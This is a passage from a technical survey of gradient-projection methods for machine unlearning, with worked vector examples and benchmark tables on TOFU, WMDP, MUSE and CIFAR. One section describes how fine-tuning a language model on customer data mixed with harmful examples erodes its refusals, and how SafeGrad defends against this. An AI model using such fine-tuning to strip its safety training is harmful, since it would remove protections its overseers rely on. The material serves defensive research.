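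The recovery stage protects the displacement $\theta - \theta_0$ from the original weights $\theta_0$. A step along $-g_r$ moves the model back toward $\theta_0$ when $g_r \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$ is positive. In that case, the client removes the gradient's component along the displacement and rescales the result to the gradient's original length. The server then averages the gradients from all remaining clients and takes the step. By the Pythagorean theorem, a step perpendicular to the displacement increases the distance from $\theta_0$ at any learning rate, so the guarantee is exact rather than first-order.

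Pan and colleagues used a backdoor to measure forgetting. They added a small pattern to the departing client's images and changed the labels, so the trained model misclassified any image with the pattern. The attack success rate measures how much of the backdoor remains in the model. The next table compares recovery with and without projection for ten clients that each hold half of the classes. Both versions started from the same unlearned model, which had an attack success rate of zero.

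| Dataset | Attack success, original model | After recovery, with projection | After recovery, without projection | Retained accuracy, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.7% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 87.4% and 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 2.4% | 34.0% | 65.9% and 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 45.8% and 46.2% |

This is good evidence because only the recovery step differs. Projection prevented more than 90 percent of the rebound on the first two datasets and about 60 percent on the third. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) warns that low recovery of forgotten knowledge may only mean that a model has become worse at learning anything. Here the retained accuracies differ by at most 0.4 points, so projection did not make the model worse at learning in general.

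A backdoor is a favorable test, though, because nothing in the retained data teaches the model to respond to the pattern, so almost any rebound is unwanted. With ordinary forgotten images, some of the rebound is legitimate generalization, as Pan and colleagues point out. The displacement does not separate such generalization from relearning. It also mixes forgetting with accidental damage from the unlearning stage, so preventing the model from moving back along it can block some repairs of that damage.

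Other researchers later tested FedOSD, with mixed results. In *FedCARE*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that it completely removes a backdoor on CIFAR-10. But when they unlearned a client's ordinary data, accuracy on the classes containing that data fell below the retrained model's (73.3 percent against 78.6 percent), so FedOSD removed more than retraining would have. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) compares FedOSD with plain fine-tuning on a small CIFAR-10 network in three settings. Fine-tuning had the smaller average gap in two of them (1.30 against 1.42, and 1.04 against 1.23), and FedOSD in the third (1.34 against 1.99). Both papers test the entire method, including its unlearning stage, so the recovery projection may not be responsible for the weaker results.

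Li and colleagues also tested a narrower projection in their own method. It stops only the model's last layer from moving back toward its original weights, while the clients freeze the earlier layers. With ordinary recovery, the attack success rate rebounded to 45.8 percent. Projection alone reduced this to 29.6 percent (the paper's text gives 36.6), freezing alone reduced it to 20.7 percent, and using both reduced it to zero. The earlier layers were free to move back in the projection-only run, so the result is little evidence about projecting all the weights, as FedOSD does. It does show that protecting one part of the network is not enough if the forgotten features can return in another.

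### Protecting a safety gradient during later fine-tuning

Unlearning still needs protection after recovery, because later fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring forgotten content back, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes. The closest well-tested method, SafeGrad, protects safety training instead of unlearning. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes its language model on customers' data. If a customer mixes in harmful examples, the model may stop refusing dangerous requests.

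At each step, SafeGrad computes the gradients of the customer's task and of a safety loss. The safety loss measures how far the model's output probabilities on about 100 harmful prompts have moved from those of the original model. Because this loss should stay low, the two gradients conflict when the angle between them is obtuse. The safety gradient serves as $u$. If the gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the component of the customer's gradient that lies along the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the result, whether or not the gradients conflict.

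Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of sentences, with harmful examples making up 5 to 25 percent of the data. On average, 49.4 percent of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.0 percent with SafeGrad. Accuracy on sentiment classification fell only from 94.3 to 93.7 percent.

The projection probably accounts for only part of SafeGrad's benefit. The cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. By the squared-sine rule, projection at a cosine of −0.05 removes 0.25 percent of the progress on the customer's task. If the two gradients were equally long, adding them without projection would achieve 95 percent of SafeGrad's safety progress. Projection becomes essential only if the customer's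 gradient is more than 20 times as long, because the sum would then raise the safety loss. That is possible early in the run, since the safety loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. No published comparison adds the same safety gradient without the projection, so the projection's contribution remains unclear. The choice of safety loss clearly matters. With only ten safety examples, a version that trained the model on written refusals left 31.5 percent of responses unsafe, compared with 4.6 percent for the standard version.

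Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, found much weaker protection. They updated all the weights of Llama-3-8B, whereas Yi and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights. When 10 percent of the examples in a set of math problems were harmful, SafeGrad reduced unsafe responses from 27.6 to 18.5 percent. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because Liu and colleagues used a different classifier to judge the responses. Even after training on entirely harmless data with SafeGrad, 13.1 percent of responses were classified as unsafe. Liu and colleagues were also testing SafeGrad as a rival to their own method, but it still prevented only about half of the increase in unsafe responses. SafeGrad took 1.47 hours, compared with 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning.

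The equivalent for unlearning would be to use the unlearned model as the reference and penalize changes in its outputs on the forgotten material. SafeGrad's results make this worth trying, but they concern refusals, and a model can refuse to answer while still retaining the information. The conflict would also differ, because customers' harmful examples directly contradict the safety training, whereas retained data should not contain the forgotten examples.

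Protecting the forget gradient during later fine-tuning also requires keeping the forget set, which may not be allowed if a person has requested erasure. FedOSD needs only the original weights, but these still contain the influence of the deleted data. For image generators, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes using retained concepts that look similar to the erased one in place of the forget set, and projecting later updates off the directions that these concepts activate. This probably also makes the model slower to learn anything new that resembles the erased concept.

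## Projecting the forgetting update, or both updates

Projecting the retain gradient preserves earlier forgetting but cannot make the model forget. Most methods that do make it forget therefore correct the unlearning direction $u$ instead, so that forgetting does less damage to performance on the retained data.

One reason for this choice is that gradient ascent is destructive. When Wang and colleagues used it to remove 5 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU from Llama-2-7B, the model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.63 to zero. Another reason is that the retain set for a language model is only a small sample of what the model should keep. Training on it can cause overfitting, so Wang and colleagues use it only to limit the forgetting update. Xiao and colleagues treat retention as the main task and allow forgetting only where it does not harm retention.

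### From GEM to GRU

GEM, a continual-learning method from 2017, finds its corrected update by solving a small quadratic program with one constraint for each earlier task. In unlearning, forgetting takes the place of the new task, and the retained data replaces the earlier ones. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu et al., 2020) introduced PCGrad for training one model on several tasks at once. No task has priority in that setting, so when two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each away from the other.

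GRU, the method of Wang and colleagues, is one-sided like GEM but has a single constraint. At each step, it solves

$$\min_v \|v - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_r \cdot v \ge 0$$

where $u$ can be the gradient of any unlearning loss. The constraint means that a step along $-v$ does not raise the retain loss, to first order. The solution adds just enough of the retain gradient to meet it:

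$$v = u + \frac{\max(-u \cdot g_r,\, 0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

In the worked example, $g_f = (4,0)$, $g_r = (3,4)$ and $u = (-4,0)$. GRU adds $12/25$ of $g_r$ to $u$ and gets $(-2.56, 1.92)$. The corrected step raises the forget loss by $10.24\eta$, compared with $16\eta$ for pure ascent, and leaves the retain loss unchanged. The squared-sine rule again gives the fraction of forgetting that remains, which is 64 percent here.

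Wang and colleagues prove that GRU, with a small enough learning rate, converges either to a local minimum of the unlearning loss or to a point where $u$ and $g_r$ are exactly opposite. They call the second outcome degenerate and suggest drawing a new batch to escape it. But a constrained search should normally end there, because no small step from that point can increase forgetting without raising the retain loss. A new batch lets the run continue, but further forgetting then raises the loss on the retained data.

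### How well GRU works

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Forget quality is the logarithm of a score for similarity to the retrained model, so zero is perfect. NPO is the gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% forgotten | Usefulness | Forget quality, 10% forgotten | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | −16.9 | 0.00 | −14.4 | 0.00 |
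| Gradient ascent with GRU | −3.5 | 0.52 | −12.2 | 0.31 |
| NPO | −10.9 | 0.49 | −8.7 | 0.29 |
| NPO with GRU | −10.0 | 0.54 | −2.5 | 0.46 |
| NPO plus retain loss | −11.9 | 0.53 | −12.6 | 0.48 |
| NPO plus retain loss, with GRU | −8.2 | 0.57 | −2.9 | 0.50 |

Comparing NPO with and without GRU is not entirely fair, since plain NPO uses no retained data. NPO plus the retain loss is a better baseline. With 10 percent forgotten, NPO with GRU has much better forget quality than this baseline and almost the same usefulness. With 5 percent forgotten, the advantage is small. The retain loss usually has a fixed weight of 1 in such baselines, and tuning that weight might narrow the difference.

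If the unlearning loss already includes the retain loss, GRU may have nothing to correct. In experiments using gradient ascent plus the retain loss, Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the newest batch in GRU's moving average of retain gradients. At weights of 0.8 and above, the results were the same as without GRU.

A separate test on the smaller model Phi-1.5 controlled for retained performance by blending each unlearned model with the original until it kept 85, 90 or 95 percent of the original's usefulness. GRU improved forget quality in all twelve comparisons. For example, with 5 percent forgotten and 90 percent of usefulness kept, it raised NPO's forget quality from −20.1 to −12.9, compared with −28.8 for the original model. This test is better evidence than the table because it compares equally useful models. However, even the corrected model remained far from the retrained one.

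In experiments on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with the MMLU exam. The original model answered 58.1 percent of the exam correctly. After unlearning with NPO, it scored 30.3 percent without GRU and 37.0 percent with it. Adding the retain loss raised these scores to 47.2 and 50.3 percent. In all four cases, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. GRU made little difference to accuracy on the cybersecurity questions.

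MUSE tests the removal of news articles and books. The original model scored 69.4 on questions about retained material. NPO plus the retain loss reduced this to 23.6 without GRU and 30.7 with it, while gradient ascent reduced it to zero without GRU and 6.7 with it. Such large drops would not occur with GRU if its constraint held exactly for all retained knowledge, but the constraint holds only to first order and only for the retain gradient estimated from small batches.

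The MUSE results also show that the correction does not prevent excessive forgetting. The retrained model scored 30.1 on questions about the forgotten material, while all of these unlearned models scored zero, with or without GRU.

Wang and colleagues also propose TRU, a version for cases where no retained data is available. It fine-tunes the model on one example to be forgotten, or a small batch, and records how the weights change. Subtracting this change should remove the example, but TRU first corrects the change so that subtracting it doesn't raise the loss on the other examples to be forgotten. These other examples substitute for retained data because both depend on many of the same language abilities. TRU then subtracts the average of the corrected changes. With 5 percent of TOFU forgotten, TRU reached a forget quality of −7.3 and a usefulness of 0.53, both better than plain NPO.

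### The trap of correcting only one update

GRU's step keeps the retain loss level but doesn't repair any damage. Many methods therefore add the retain gradient to the projected forgetting update. In the worked example, this gives

$$(-2.56,\ 1.92) + (3,\ 4) = (0.44,\ 5.92)$$

This step lowers the forget loss by $1.76\eta$, so the model relearns the forget set. After projection, the forgetting update no longer affects the retain loss, but it raises the forget loss by only $10.24\eta$, while the uncorrected retain gradient lowers it by $12\eta$. The next table compares the possible combinations, with all changes in units of $\eta$.

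| Update | Vector | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent alone | (−4, 0) | +16 | +12 |
| Projected ascent alone (GRU) | (−2.56, 1.92) | +10.24 | 0 |
| Ascent plus retain gradient | (−1, 4) | +4 | −13 |
| Projected ascent plus retain gradient | (0.44, 5.92) | −1.76 | −25 |
| Ascent plus projected retain gradient | (−4, 4) | +16 | −4 |
| Both projected | (−2.56, 5.92) | +10.24 | −16 |

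The plain sum of $u$ and $g_r$ forgets more than the sum in which only $u$ is projected, because projecting $u$ adds a multiple of $g_r$ to it. The corrected sum equals $u + 1.48\,g_r$, so the projection has the same effect as raising the weight on retention by 48 percent.

In general, a one-sided correction followed by the full retain gradient raises the forget loss only if

$$\|g_f\| \sin^2\alpha > \|g_r\| \cos\alpha$$

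When the gradients are equal in length, adding the projected forgetting update to the retain update raises the forget loss only if the conflict angle is above 51.8 degrees, whereas the plain sum raises it at any angle above zero. At smaller angles, or with a longer retain gradient, the projected forgetting update needs more weight. In the worked example, the weight must exceed 1.17.

Xiao and colleagues use this one-sided form in their adaptation of PCGrad to unlearning. In their run on WMDP's cybersecurity data, the average cosine between the two gradients corresponds to a conflict angle of 59 degrees, which is safe if the gradients are about equally long. The combined step had an average cosine of 0.29 with the unlearning gradient, compared with 0.50 for the plain sum, so it still promoted forgetting, but less directly. This fits their aim to put retention first, though someone who mainly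 needs reliable forgetting might choose differently.

The trap matters less if the gradients barely conflict. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also combines a projected forgetting gradient with the full retain gradient, but it updates only one layer of the model, the one where the activations for forgotten and retained text have the least mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence). In one model, the cosine between the two gradients was closer to zero in such a layer than in the layer with the most mutual information. The projection helped retention only a little. Removing it lowered the MMLU score of Yi-6B-Chat from 60.3 to 58.4 percent and left accuracy on WMDP almost unchanged (27.4 percent instead of 27.5).

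Later training on retained data can also undo forgetting. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) first projects the forgetting update, then repairs the damage in a separate stage without projection. The projection protects the model's output probabilities on retained data instead of its ordinary retain loss. When more terms were added to the repair loss, the share of retained questions answered correctly rose from 83 to 90 percent, but successful forgetting fell from 48 to 43 percent. The test had only 100 forgotten questions, so the five-point drop could be chance. However, the model's answers also overlapped more with the forgotten text (0.61 instead of 0.52), which supports the paper's conclusion that the repair brought content back. This happened even though one of the added terms was meant to discourage relearning.

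### Projecting both updates

If each update is perpendicular to the other side's original gradient, neither undoes the other's effect. In the worked example, the two-sided correction raises the forget loss by $10.24\eta$ and lowers the retain loss by $16\eta$. Both results are better than those of the plain sum.

This correction is also a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the conflict:

$$v = \left(1 + \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|^2}\right) g_r + \left(1 + \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\right) u$$

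The weights are 1.48 and 1.75 in the example. The shorter gradient always gets the larger weight, so two-sided projection partly balances the two tasks. If the gradients have the same length, the weights are equal, and the result points in the same direction as the plain sum. Projection then only makes the step longer, as a higher learning rate would.

A fixed weighted sum could therefore reproduce any single step, but the right weights change during the run. *GDR-GMA* tested nine fixed weights on the ascent gradient, from 0.1 to 0.9, on CIFAR-10, and all failed. At 0.3 and below, both losses barely changed, and at 0.4 and above, both rose. A weight between 0.3 and 0.4 might have worked better, but the narrow range is a good reason to adjust the weights automatically.

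*GDR-GMA* projects the current forget gradient and the current retain gradient away from each other when they conflict. It then takes the stored gradients for the other forgotten images and averages those that conflict with the original retain gradient. If the projected retain gradient conflicts with this average, the method projects it again, this time off the average. Using a single projection off the average avoids turning the update too far from its original direction, but it does not guarantee that the step is harmless for each image.

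After the extra projection, the retain update may no longer be perpendicular to the current forget gradient. This is usually harmless because the forgotten images rarely conflict with one another, so removing a component shared by other forgotten images tends to push the update toward forgetting the current ones too.

An ablation on a ResNet-18, with a random 20 percent of CIFAR-10 forgotten, shows the effect of each correction:

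| Conflicts corrected | Forget-set accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.00% | 100.00% | 94.00% | 0 |
| None | 90.21% | 96.21% | 90.65% | 4.89 |
| Current forget and retain gradients | 93.68% | 98.55% | 91.88% | 2.56 |
| Retain gradient and other forgotten images | 93.29% | 98.30% | 91.62% | 2.88 |
| Both | 93.84% | 99.22% | 92.40% | 2.04 |

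The four differences in the uncorrected row actually average about 4.99, but this hardly affects the comparison. Correcting either conflict removes almost half the gap. Correcting both reduces it slightly further, from 2.56 to 2.04, but this improvement is small compared with the variation between runs. Conflicts among the forgotten images were so rare that correcting them did not help.

In this test, projection made the model forget less. The uncorrected model misclassified too many forgotten images, and projection raised its accuracy on them to the target. More surprisingly, retain accuracy rose by two points when the method projected only the retain gradient, even though this should slow learning on retained data. This may be because the method also adjusts the relative size of the two updates throughout the run. The ablation always projects the current forget and retain gradients together,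 so it does not show how much each projection contributes.

### What a dominance theorem leaves out

*Machine Unlearning via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting and Multi-stage Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the same two-sided correction and gives conditions under which it should beat a fixed weighted sum. The theorem assumes that both gradients have length 1 and that their cosine $c$ is positive. It compares the weighted sum

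$$(1-w)\,g_r - w\,g_f$$

with the same sum after each gradient has been projected away from the other. One score measures how far a step goes along $g_r$. The other measures how far it goes toward forgetting, but only in the direction perpendicular to $g_r$. The theorem states that projection does not lower either score if $w \ge c/(1+c)$. At the worked example's cosine of 0.6, this means a weight of at least 0.375.

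The forgetting score omits the part of the forget gradient along $g_r$, although movement in that direction also changes the forget loss. When forgetting is measured with the whole forget gradient, projection increases it only if $w \le 1/(1+c)$. In the example, projection therefore improves both losses only for weights between 0.375 and 0.625. At a weight of 0.8, the theorem's forgetting score rises from 0.64 to 0.74, but the first-order increase in the forget loss drops from $0.68\eta$ to $0.51\eta$.

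The same omission hides the problem with correcting only one gradient. According to the paper, projecting only the forget gradient is a strict improvement at every weight above zero. But at a weight of 0.5, it reduces the rise in the forget loss from $0.2\eta$ to $0.02\eta$ without changing the forgetting score, because all of the loss is along $g_r$.

Even within the range where both losses improve, the comparison favors projection. The projected sum is exactly $1 + c$ times an ordinary weighted sum with a different weight. At $w = 0.5$, the weight is the same, so the whole improvement comes from taking a step 1.6 times as long. Full projection also narrows the set of possible directions, although the paper describes projection as enlarging it. The ordinary sum can point anywhere between $g_r$ and $-g_f$, while the projected sum covers only the middle of that range.

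The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer projection over a well-chosen weight and learning rate. The method still did well in experiments. With 10 percent of Tiny ImageNet forgotten, its average gap on a ResNet-18 was 8.87, compared with 14.34 for the best competing method. But the method also reweights individual examples, smooths the gradients over time and chooses a new weight at each step, so we can't tell from this result how much the projection helped.

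### Protecting every example in a retain batch

A forgetting update can harm individual retain examples even when it does not conflict with their average gradient. OrthoGrad (Shamsian et al.) therefore makes the update perpendicular to the gradient of every example in a retain batch.

The geometric argument begins with the set of all weights that leave the loss on each of $N$ retained examples unchanged. If the examples' gradients are linearly independent, this set is a smooth surface with $N$ fewer dimensions than the full space of weights. A small step stays on the surface, to first order, if it is perpendicular to all $N$ gradients. Doing this for the whole retain set would be too slow, so OrthoGrad draws a batch of $k$ examples at each step. It uses a QR decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, to find perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that span the same space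 as the examples' gradients. It then removes everything in that space from the unlearning direction:

$$u_\perp = u - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u \cdot q_i)\, q_i$$

OrthoGrad blocks any change to a retain example's loss, while GEM blocks only increases. Suppose that the retain batch contains two examples with gradients $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$, and that $u = (-4,0)$. The two gradients span the whole plane, so OrthoGrad removes all of $u$ and the model forgets nothing. Under GEM's constraints, the closest permitted update is $(-2.56, 1.92)$. It raises the forget loss by $10.24\eta$, leaves the first example's loss unchanged and lowers the second's by $15.36\eta$. In a real network with millions of weights, a batch blocks only a tiny fraction of the directions, but these may be those that matter most for forgetting.

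OrthoGrad then adds the average retain gradient with an adjustable weight, so the problem with one-sided correction applies here too. It also trains only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model.

With the full method, the speech-recognition model Whisper-Tiny got 98.5 percent of the words wrong in new recordings of the forgotten speaker. Its error rate on the general test recordings rose only from 11.1 to 14.0 percent, whereas *GDR-GMA* raised it to 32.5 percent. Most of this advantage came from the adapters. Training them instead of the whole model lowered the test error from 26.9 to 16.4 percent, and adding the retain gradient lowered it to 14.0. Using individual gradients instead of their average had lowered it by only 2.5 points.

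A model retrained without the speaker's recordings would probably transcribe their voice about as well as any other unfamiliar voice. An error of 98.5 percent suits a speaker who doesn't want the system to transcribe them at all, but it is probably higher than retraining would produce.

Shamsian and colleagues tried to lower an image classifier's accuracy on 5,000 forgotten ImageNet pictures to the original model's test accuracy, using only 10,000 retained pictures. On a ResNet-18, the target was 69.8 percent. OrthoGrad reached 70.0 percent on the forgotten pictures and kept test accuracy at 67.6 percent, while *GDR-GMA* reached 67.4 and 67.0 percent. On a vision transformer, OrthoGrad had a test accuracy of 78.2 percent, compared with 75.5 for *GDR-GMA*, but took 2.4 times as long to run. For forgetting whole classes, SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, gave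 slightly better results than either method.

### Choosing between the gradients by sign

SAGO, from Xiao and colleagues, does not project at all. It compares the signs of $u$ and $g_r$ separately for each weight in the model. Where they agree, it uses the entry from $u$, and where they disagree, it uses the entry from $g_r$:

$$v_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i\, g_{r,i} \ge 0 \\ g_{r,i} & \text{if } u_i\, g_{r,i} < 0 \end{cases}$$

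The program can also give the two kinds of entries different weights. No entry of the result has the opposite sign from the retain gradient's, so to first order the step never raises the retain loss. The rule doesn't protect forgetting in this way, because where the retain gradient conflicts with forgetting, the rule uses the retain gradient's entry, which lowers the forget loss.

The worked example is an extreme case. In the first coordinate, $u$ is −4 and $g_r$ is 3, so SAGO uses 3. In the second, $u$ is zero, so SAGO uses zero. The resulting step along $(3,0)$ lowers the forget loss by $12\eta$, as much as plain fine-tuning does, but lowers the retain loss by only $9\eta$ instead of $25\eta$. Real unlearning gradients have few zero entries, so the coordinates where the signs agree can produce enough forgetting to compensate. In the cybersecurity run, SAGO's combined step had an average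 cosine of 0.17 with the unlearning gradient, compared with 0.29 for one-sided projection.

The example also contradicts Xiao and colleagues' theoretical claim that, with equal weights, SAGO's step is always more closely aligned with the retain gradient than the step from one-sided projection. Here the cosines are 0.60 for SAGO and 0.84 for projection. SAGO did have the higher average in their experiment (0.57 against 0.52), but the mathematics does not guarantee this.

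The next table shows results on WMDP's biosecurity questions and on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people. In each cell, the first number measures how much of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remains, and the second measures how much of the knowledge meant to be kept remains. The original models scored 64.4 and 59.8 on WMDP, and 83.2 and 85.1 on RWKU.

| Benchmark and unlearning loss | Plain sum | One-sided projection | SAGO |
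|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| WMDP, NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 10.7 / 15.5 | 2.3 / 18.8 | 3.9 / 32.1 |
| RWKU, NPO | 8.9 / 13.1 | 3.0 / 28.4 | 5.4 / 41.7 |

Xiao and colleagues tuned the methods to forget roughly equally well before comparing retention, which makes the comparison fairer than most. On WMDP, one-sided projection accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the plain sum, and SAGO adds only about one point. On RWKU, SAGO retains 13 points more than projection but forgets slightly less.

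Results for the same method differ between laboratories by much more than SAGO's advantage on WMDP. Wang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both tested NPO plus the retain loss on Zephyr-7B-beta. Without correction, the MMLU score was 47.2 percent in the first paper and 38.2 percent in the second. With GRU, the scores were 50.3 and 42.1 percent, with almost the same accuracy on the biosecurity questions. GRU improves on the plain sum in both papers, but a one-point difference between two corrections could easily come from the settings.

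## Averaging the two updates below an angle threshold

Two-sided projection is a weighted sum whose weights change with the angle between the gradients. In *CUFG*, Miao and colleagues propose a cruder method called UFG (unlearning guided by the forgetting gradient). UFG uses an ordinary fine-tuning step when the angle is large and an equal mixture of fine-tuning and gradient ascent when the angle is small. CUFG adds a schedule for forgetting easy examples first.

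UFG is meant to keep the stability of fine-tuning and add just enough ascent to make it forget. For each batch of retained images, the program does the following:

```
for each epoch:
    g_f = average gradient of the ordinary loss over the forget set
    for each retained batch:
        g_r = gradient of the ordinary loss on the batch
        if angle(g_r, g_f) < gamma:
            v = (g_r - g_f) / 2
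        else:
            v = g_r
        weights = weights - learning_rate * v
```

The forget gradient can be up to an epoch old, although the text of *CUFG* specifies real-time updates. This matters more for averaging than for angle measurement, because averaging makes the outdated vector part of the step. With 45,000 retained images in batches of 256, an epoch has 176 steps. If the correction applies at every step, the program subtracts half of the same $-g_f$ 176 times at a learning rate of 0.01. That adds up to one ascent step with a learning rate of 0.88, which is far too large for the first-order formulas to be reliable. However, the stored gradient keeps its length while the forget loss rises, so the ascent can't accelerate within an epoch as ordinary gradient ascent can.

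### When averaging serves both goals

For the averaged vector $v = \tfrac12(g_r - g_f)$, the first-order changes are

$$\Delta L_f \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\|g_f\|^2 - g_f \cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta L_r \approx -\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\|g_r\|^2 - g_f \cdot g_r\right)$$

The forget loss rises if $\|g_f\|^2$ is larger than $g_f \cdot g_r = \|g_f\|\|g_r\|\cos\alpha$, which means that $\|g_f\| > \|g_r\|\cos\alpha$. The retain loss falls if $\|g_r\| > \|g_f\|\cos\alpha$. When the angle is acute, both hold only if

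$$\cos\alpha \;<\; \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|g_r\|} \;<\; \frac{1}{\cos\alpha}$$

In the worked example, $g_f = (4,0)$ and $g_r = (3,4)$, so the length ratio is 0.8, which is within the permitted range of 0.6 to 1.67. Averaging gives $(-0.5, 2)$, which raises the forget loss by $2\eta$ and lowers the retain loss by $6.5\eta$. In the next table, only the length of the forget gradient varies, and the angle stays at 53.1 degrees. Each cell gives the change in the forget loss, then the change in the retain loss, in units of $\eta$.

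| Forget gradient | Length ratio | Plain fine-tuning | Averaging | Projecting the retain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.4 | −6 / −25 | −1 / −9.5 | 0 / −16 |
| (4, 0) | 0.8 | −12 / −25 | +2 / −6.5 | 0 / −16 |
| (10, 0) | 2.0 | −30 / −25 | +35 / +2.5 | 0 / −16 |

The model still relearns the forget set, but more slowly, when the forget gradient is short, and the correction damages performance on the retained data when it is long. Projection gives the same result in all three rows because it rescales the forget gradient to the length needed to remove the conflict. Averaging always gives $u$ and $g_r$ equal weight, whereas projection would need a weight on $u$ of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.3 to keep the forget loss constant.

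To first order, averaging never makes forgetting worse than the uncorrected step does, but part of this protection comes from halving the retain gradient. If the forget gradient is close to zero, as it may be at the start of a run, the averaged vector is approximately $\tfrac12 g_r$. The update then makes about half as much progress on the retained data and protects forgetting about as much as halving the learning rate would.

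The permitted range of length ratios narrows as the angle shrinks:

| Conflict angle | Permitted length ratio | Change in each loss when lengths are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.17 to 5.76 | 41% |
| 60° | 0.50 to 2.00 | 25% |
| 45° | 0.71 to 1.41 | 15% |
| 30° | 0.87 to 1.15 | 7% |
| 10° | 0.98 to 1.02 | 1% |

The last column shows how much the forget loss rises and the retain loss falls, as a percentage of the progress a plain step makes on the retained data. UFG applies the correction at small angles, where an equal mixture of the two updates is least likely to serve both goals. Averaging works best just below 90 degrees, where there is little conflict to correct.

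In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove the same length condition for methods that add an unlearning gradient to a retain gradient. They apply it separately to each singular direction, one of the independent directions into which a layer's gradient can be split. If the two gradients oppose each other too strongly given their lengths, a step along that direction improves one goal and harms the other. The researchers therefore leave out directions in which the combined gradient is short, because a short sum often means that two opposing parts have nearly cancelled.

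Rescaling the gradients to the same length before averaging them would fix this for UFG, because the ratio of their lengths would then be 1, which is always inside the range. Miao and colleagues neither rescale the gradients nor publish their lengths, so it is unclear how many of their averaged steps served both goals.

### What the threshold does

The angle threshold $\gamma$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees. At 0 the correction never fires, and UFG is plain fine-tuning. At 90 it fires on every batch that conflicts with the forget set at all. Miao and colleagues compare $\gamma$ to the weight on the forget loss in a weighted sum, and the comparison is a good one. Suppose the correction fires on a fraction $p$ of the steps and the gradients change slowly. The average step then follows

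$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) g_r + \frac{p}{2}\, u$$

If half the steps trigger the correction, fine-tuning gets three times the weight of ascent. In the worked example, this mixture still lowers the forget loss by an average of $5\eta$ per step, because each uncorrected step lowers it by $12\eta$ and each corrected step raises it by only $2\eta$. More than 86 percent of the steps would need correction for the model to forget anything on balance. A larger forget gradient would reduce this percentage.

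The share of corrected steps can be very sensitive to the threshold. Within an epoch, $g_f$ is fixed, so the measured angle varies mainly because each retained batch is different, and noise keeps the angles clustered below 90 degrees. Suppose the cosine averages 0.2 (an angle of 78 degrees) and varies by 0.03 from batch to batch. If the variation follows a bell curve, a threshold of 75 degrees would correct about 2 percent of the steps, and a threshold of 82 degrees would correct about 98 percent. In a search over thresholds in steps of 15 degrees, every setting would therefore correct either almost none of the steps or almost all of them.

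The update also jumps at the threshold. When $\gamma$ is 53 degrees, the worked example falls just outside it, so the program takes the full step along $(3,4)$. If $\gamma$ were 54 degrees, the program would step along $(-0.5,2)$ instead. The change in the forget loss would switch from $-12\eta$ to $+2\eta$, and about three quarters of the retain progress would disappear. The two steps always differ by $\tfrac12(g_r + g_f)$, which is not zero even at 90 degrees. A batch at 89.9 degrees barely conflicts with the forget set, yet averaging removes about half its retain progress. Projection has no such jump when it starts at 90 degrees, because the part it removes shrinks to zero there. Over hundreds of steps the jumps partly average out, but they make single steps hard to predict.

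Miao and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by grid search, trying a list of values and keeping the best. They do not report the list, the values they chose, or the score they used to choose them. If that score was the average gap, they needed the retrained model to compute it, and someone who already has that model does not need unlearning. A practical method would need a rule for setting $\gamma$ without the retrained model.

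In a sensitivity test, CUFG's forget-set error and test accuracy varied less as $\gamma$ changed than those of rival methods did as their own main settings changed. The comparison is difficult to interpret because the other settings were quantities such as a learning rate or a sparsity penalty, and a reasonable range for a learning rate has no natural equivalent in degrees. Low sensitivity could also mean that most of the thresholds tested fell on the same side of the measured angles.

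*Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also corrects only conflicts that exceed a tolerance. Chen and colleagues instead start with the improvement the user requires and derive the condition for a correction from it.

### Forgetting from easy to hard

CUFG runs UFG in stages, starting with the images that are easiest to forget. Before unlearning, it scores each image's difficulty using the original model's confidence in that image. Images near a decision boundary, where the model is unsure, count as easy. CUFG then sorts the forget set from easiest to hardest, splits it into $n$ separate groups, and runs UFG on each group in turn for an equal share of the 10 epochs. At each stage, the forget gradient is the average over the current group only.

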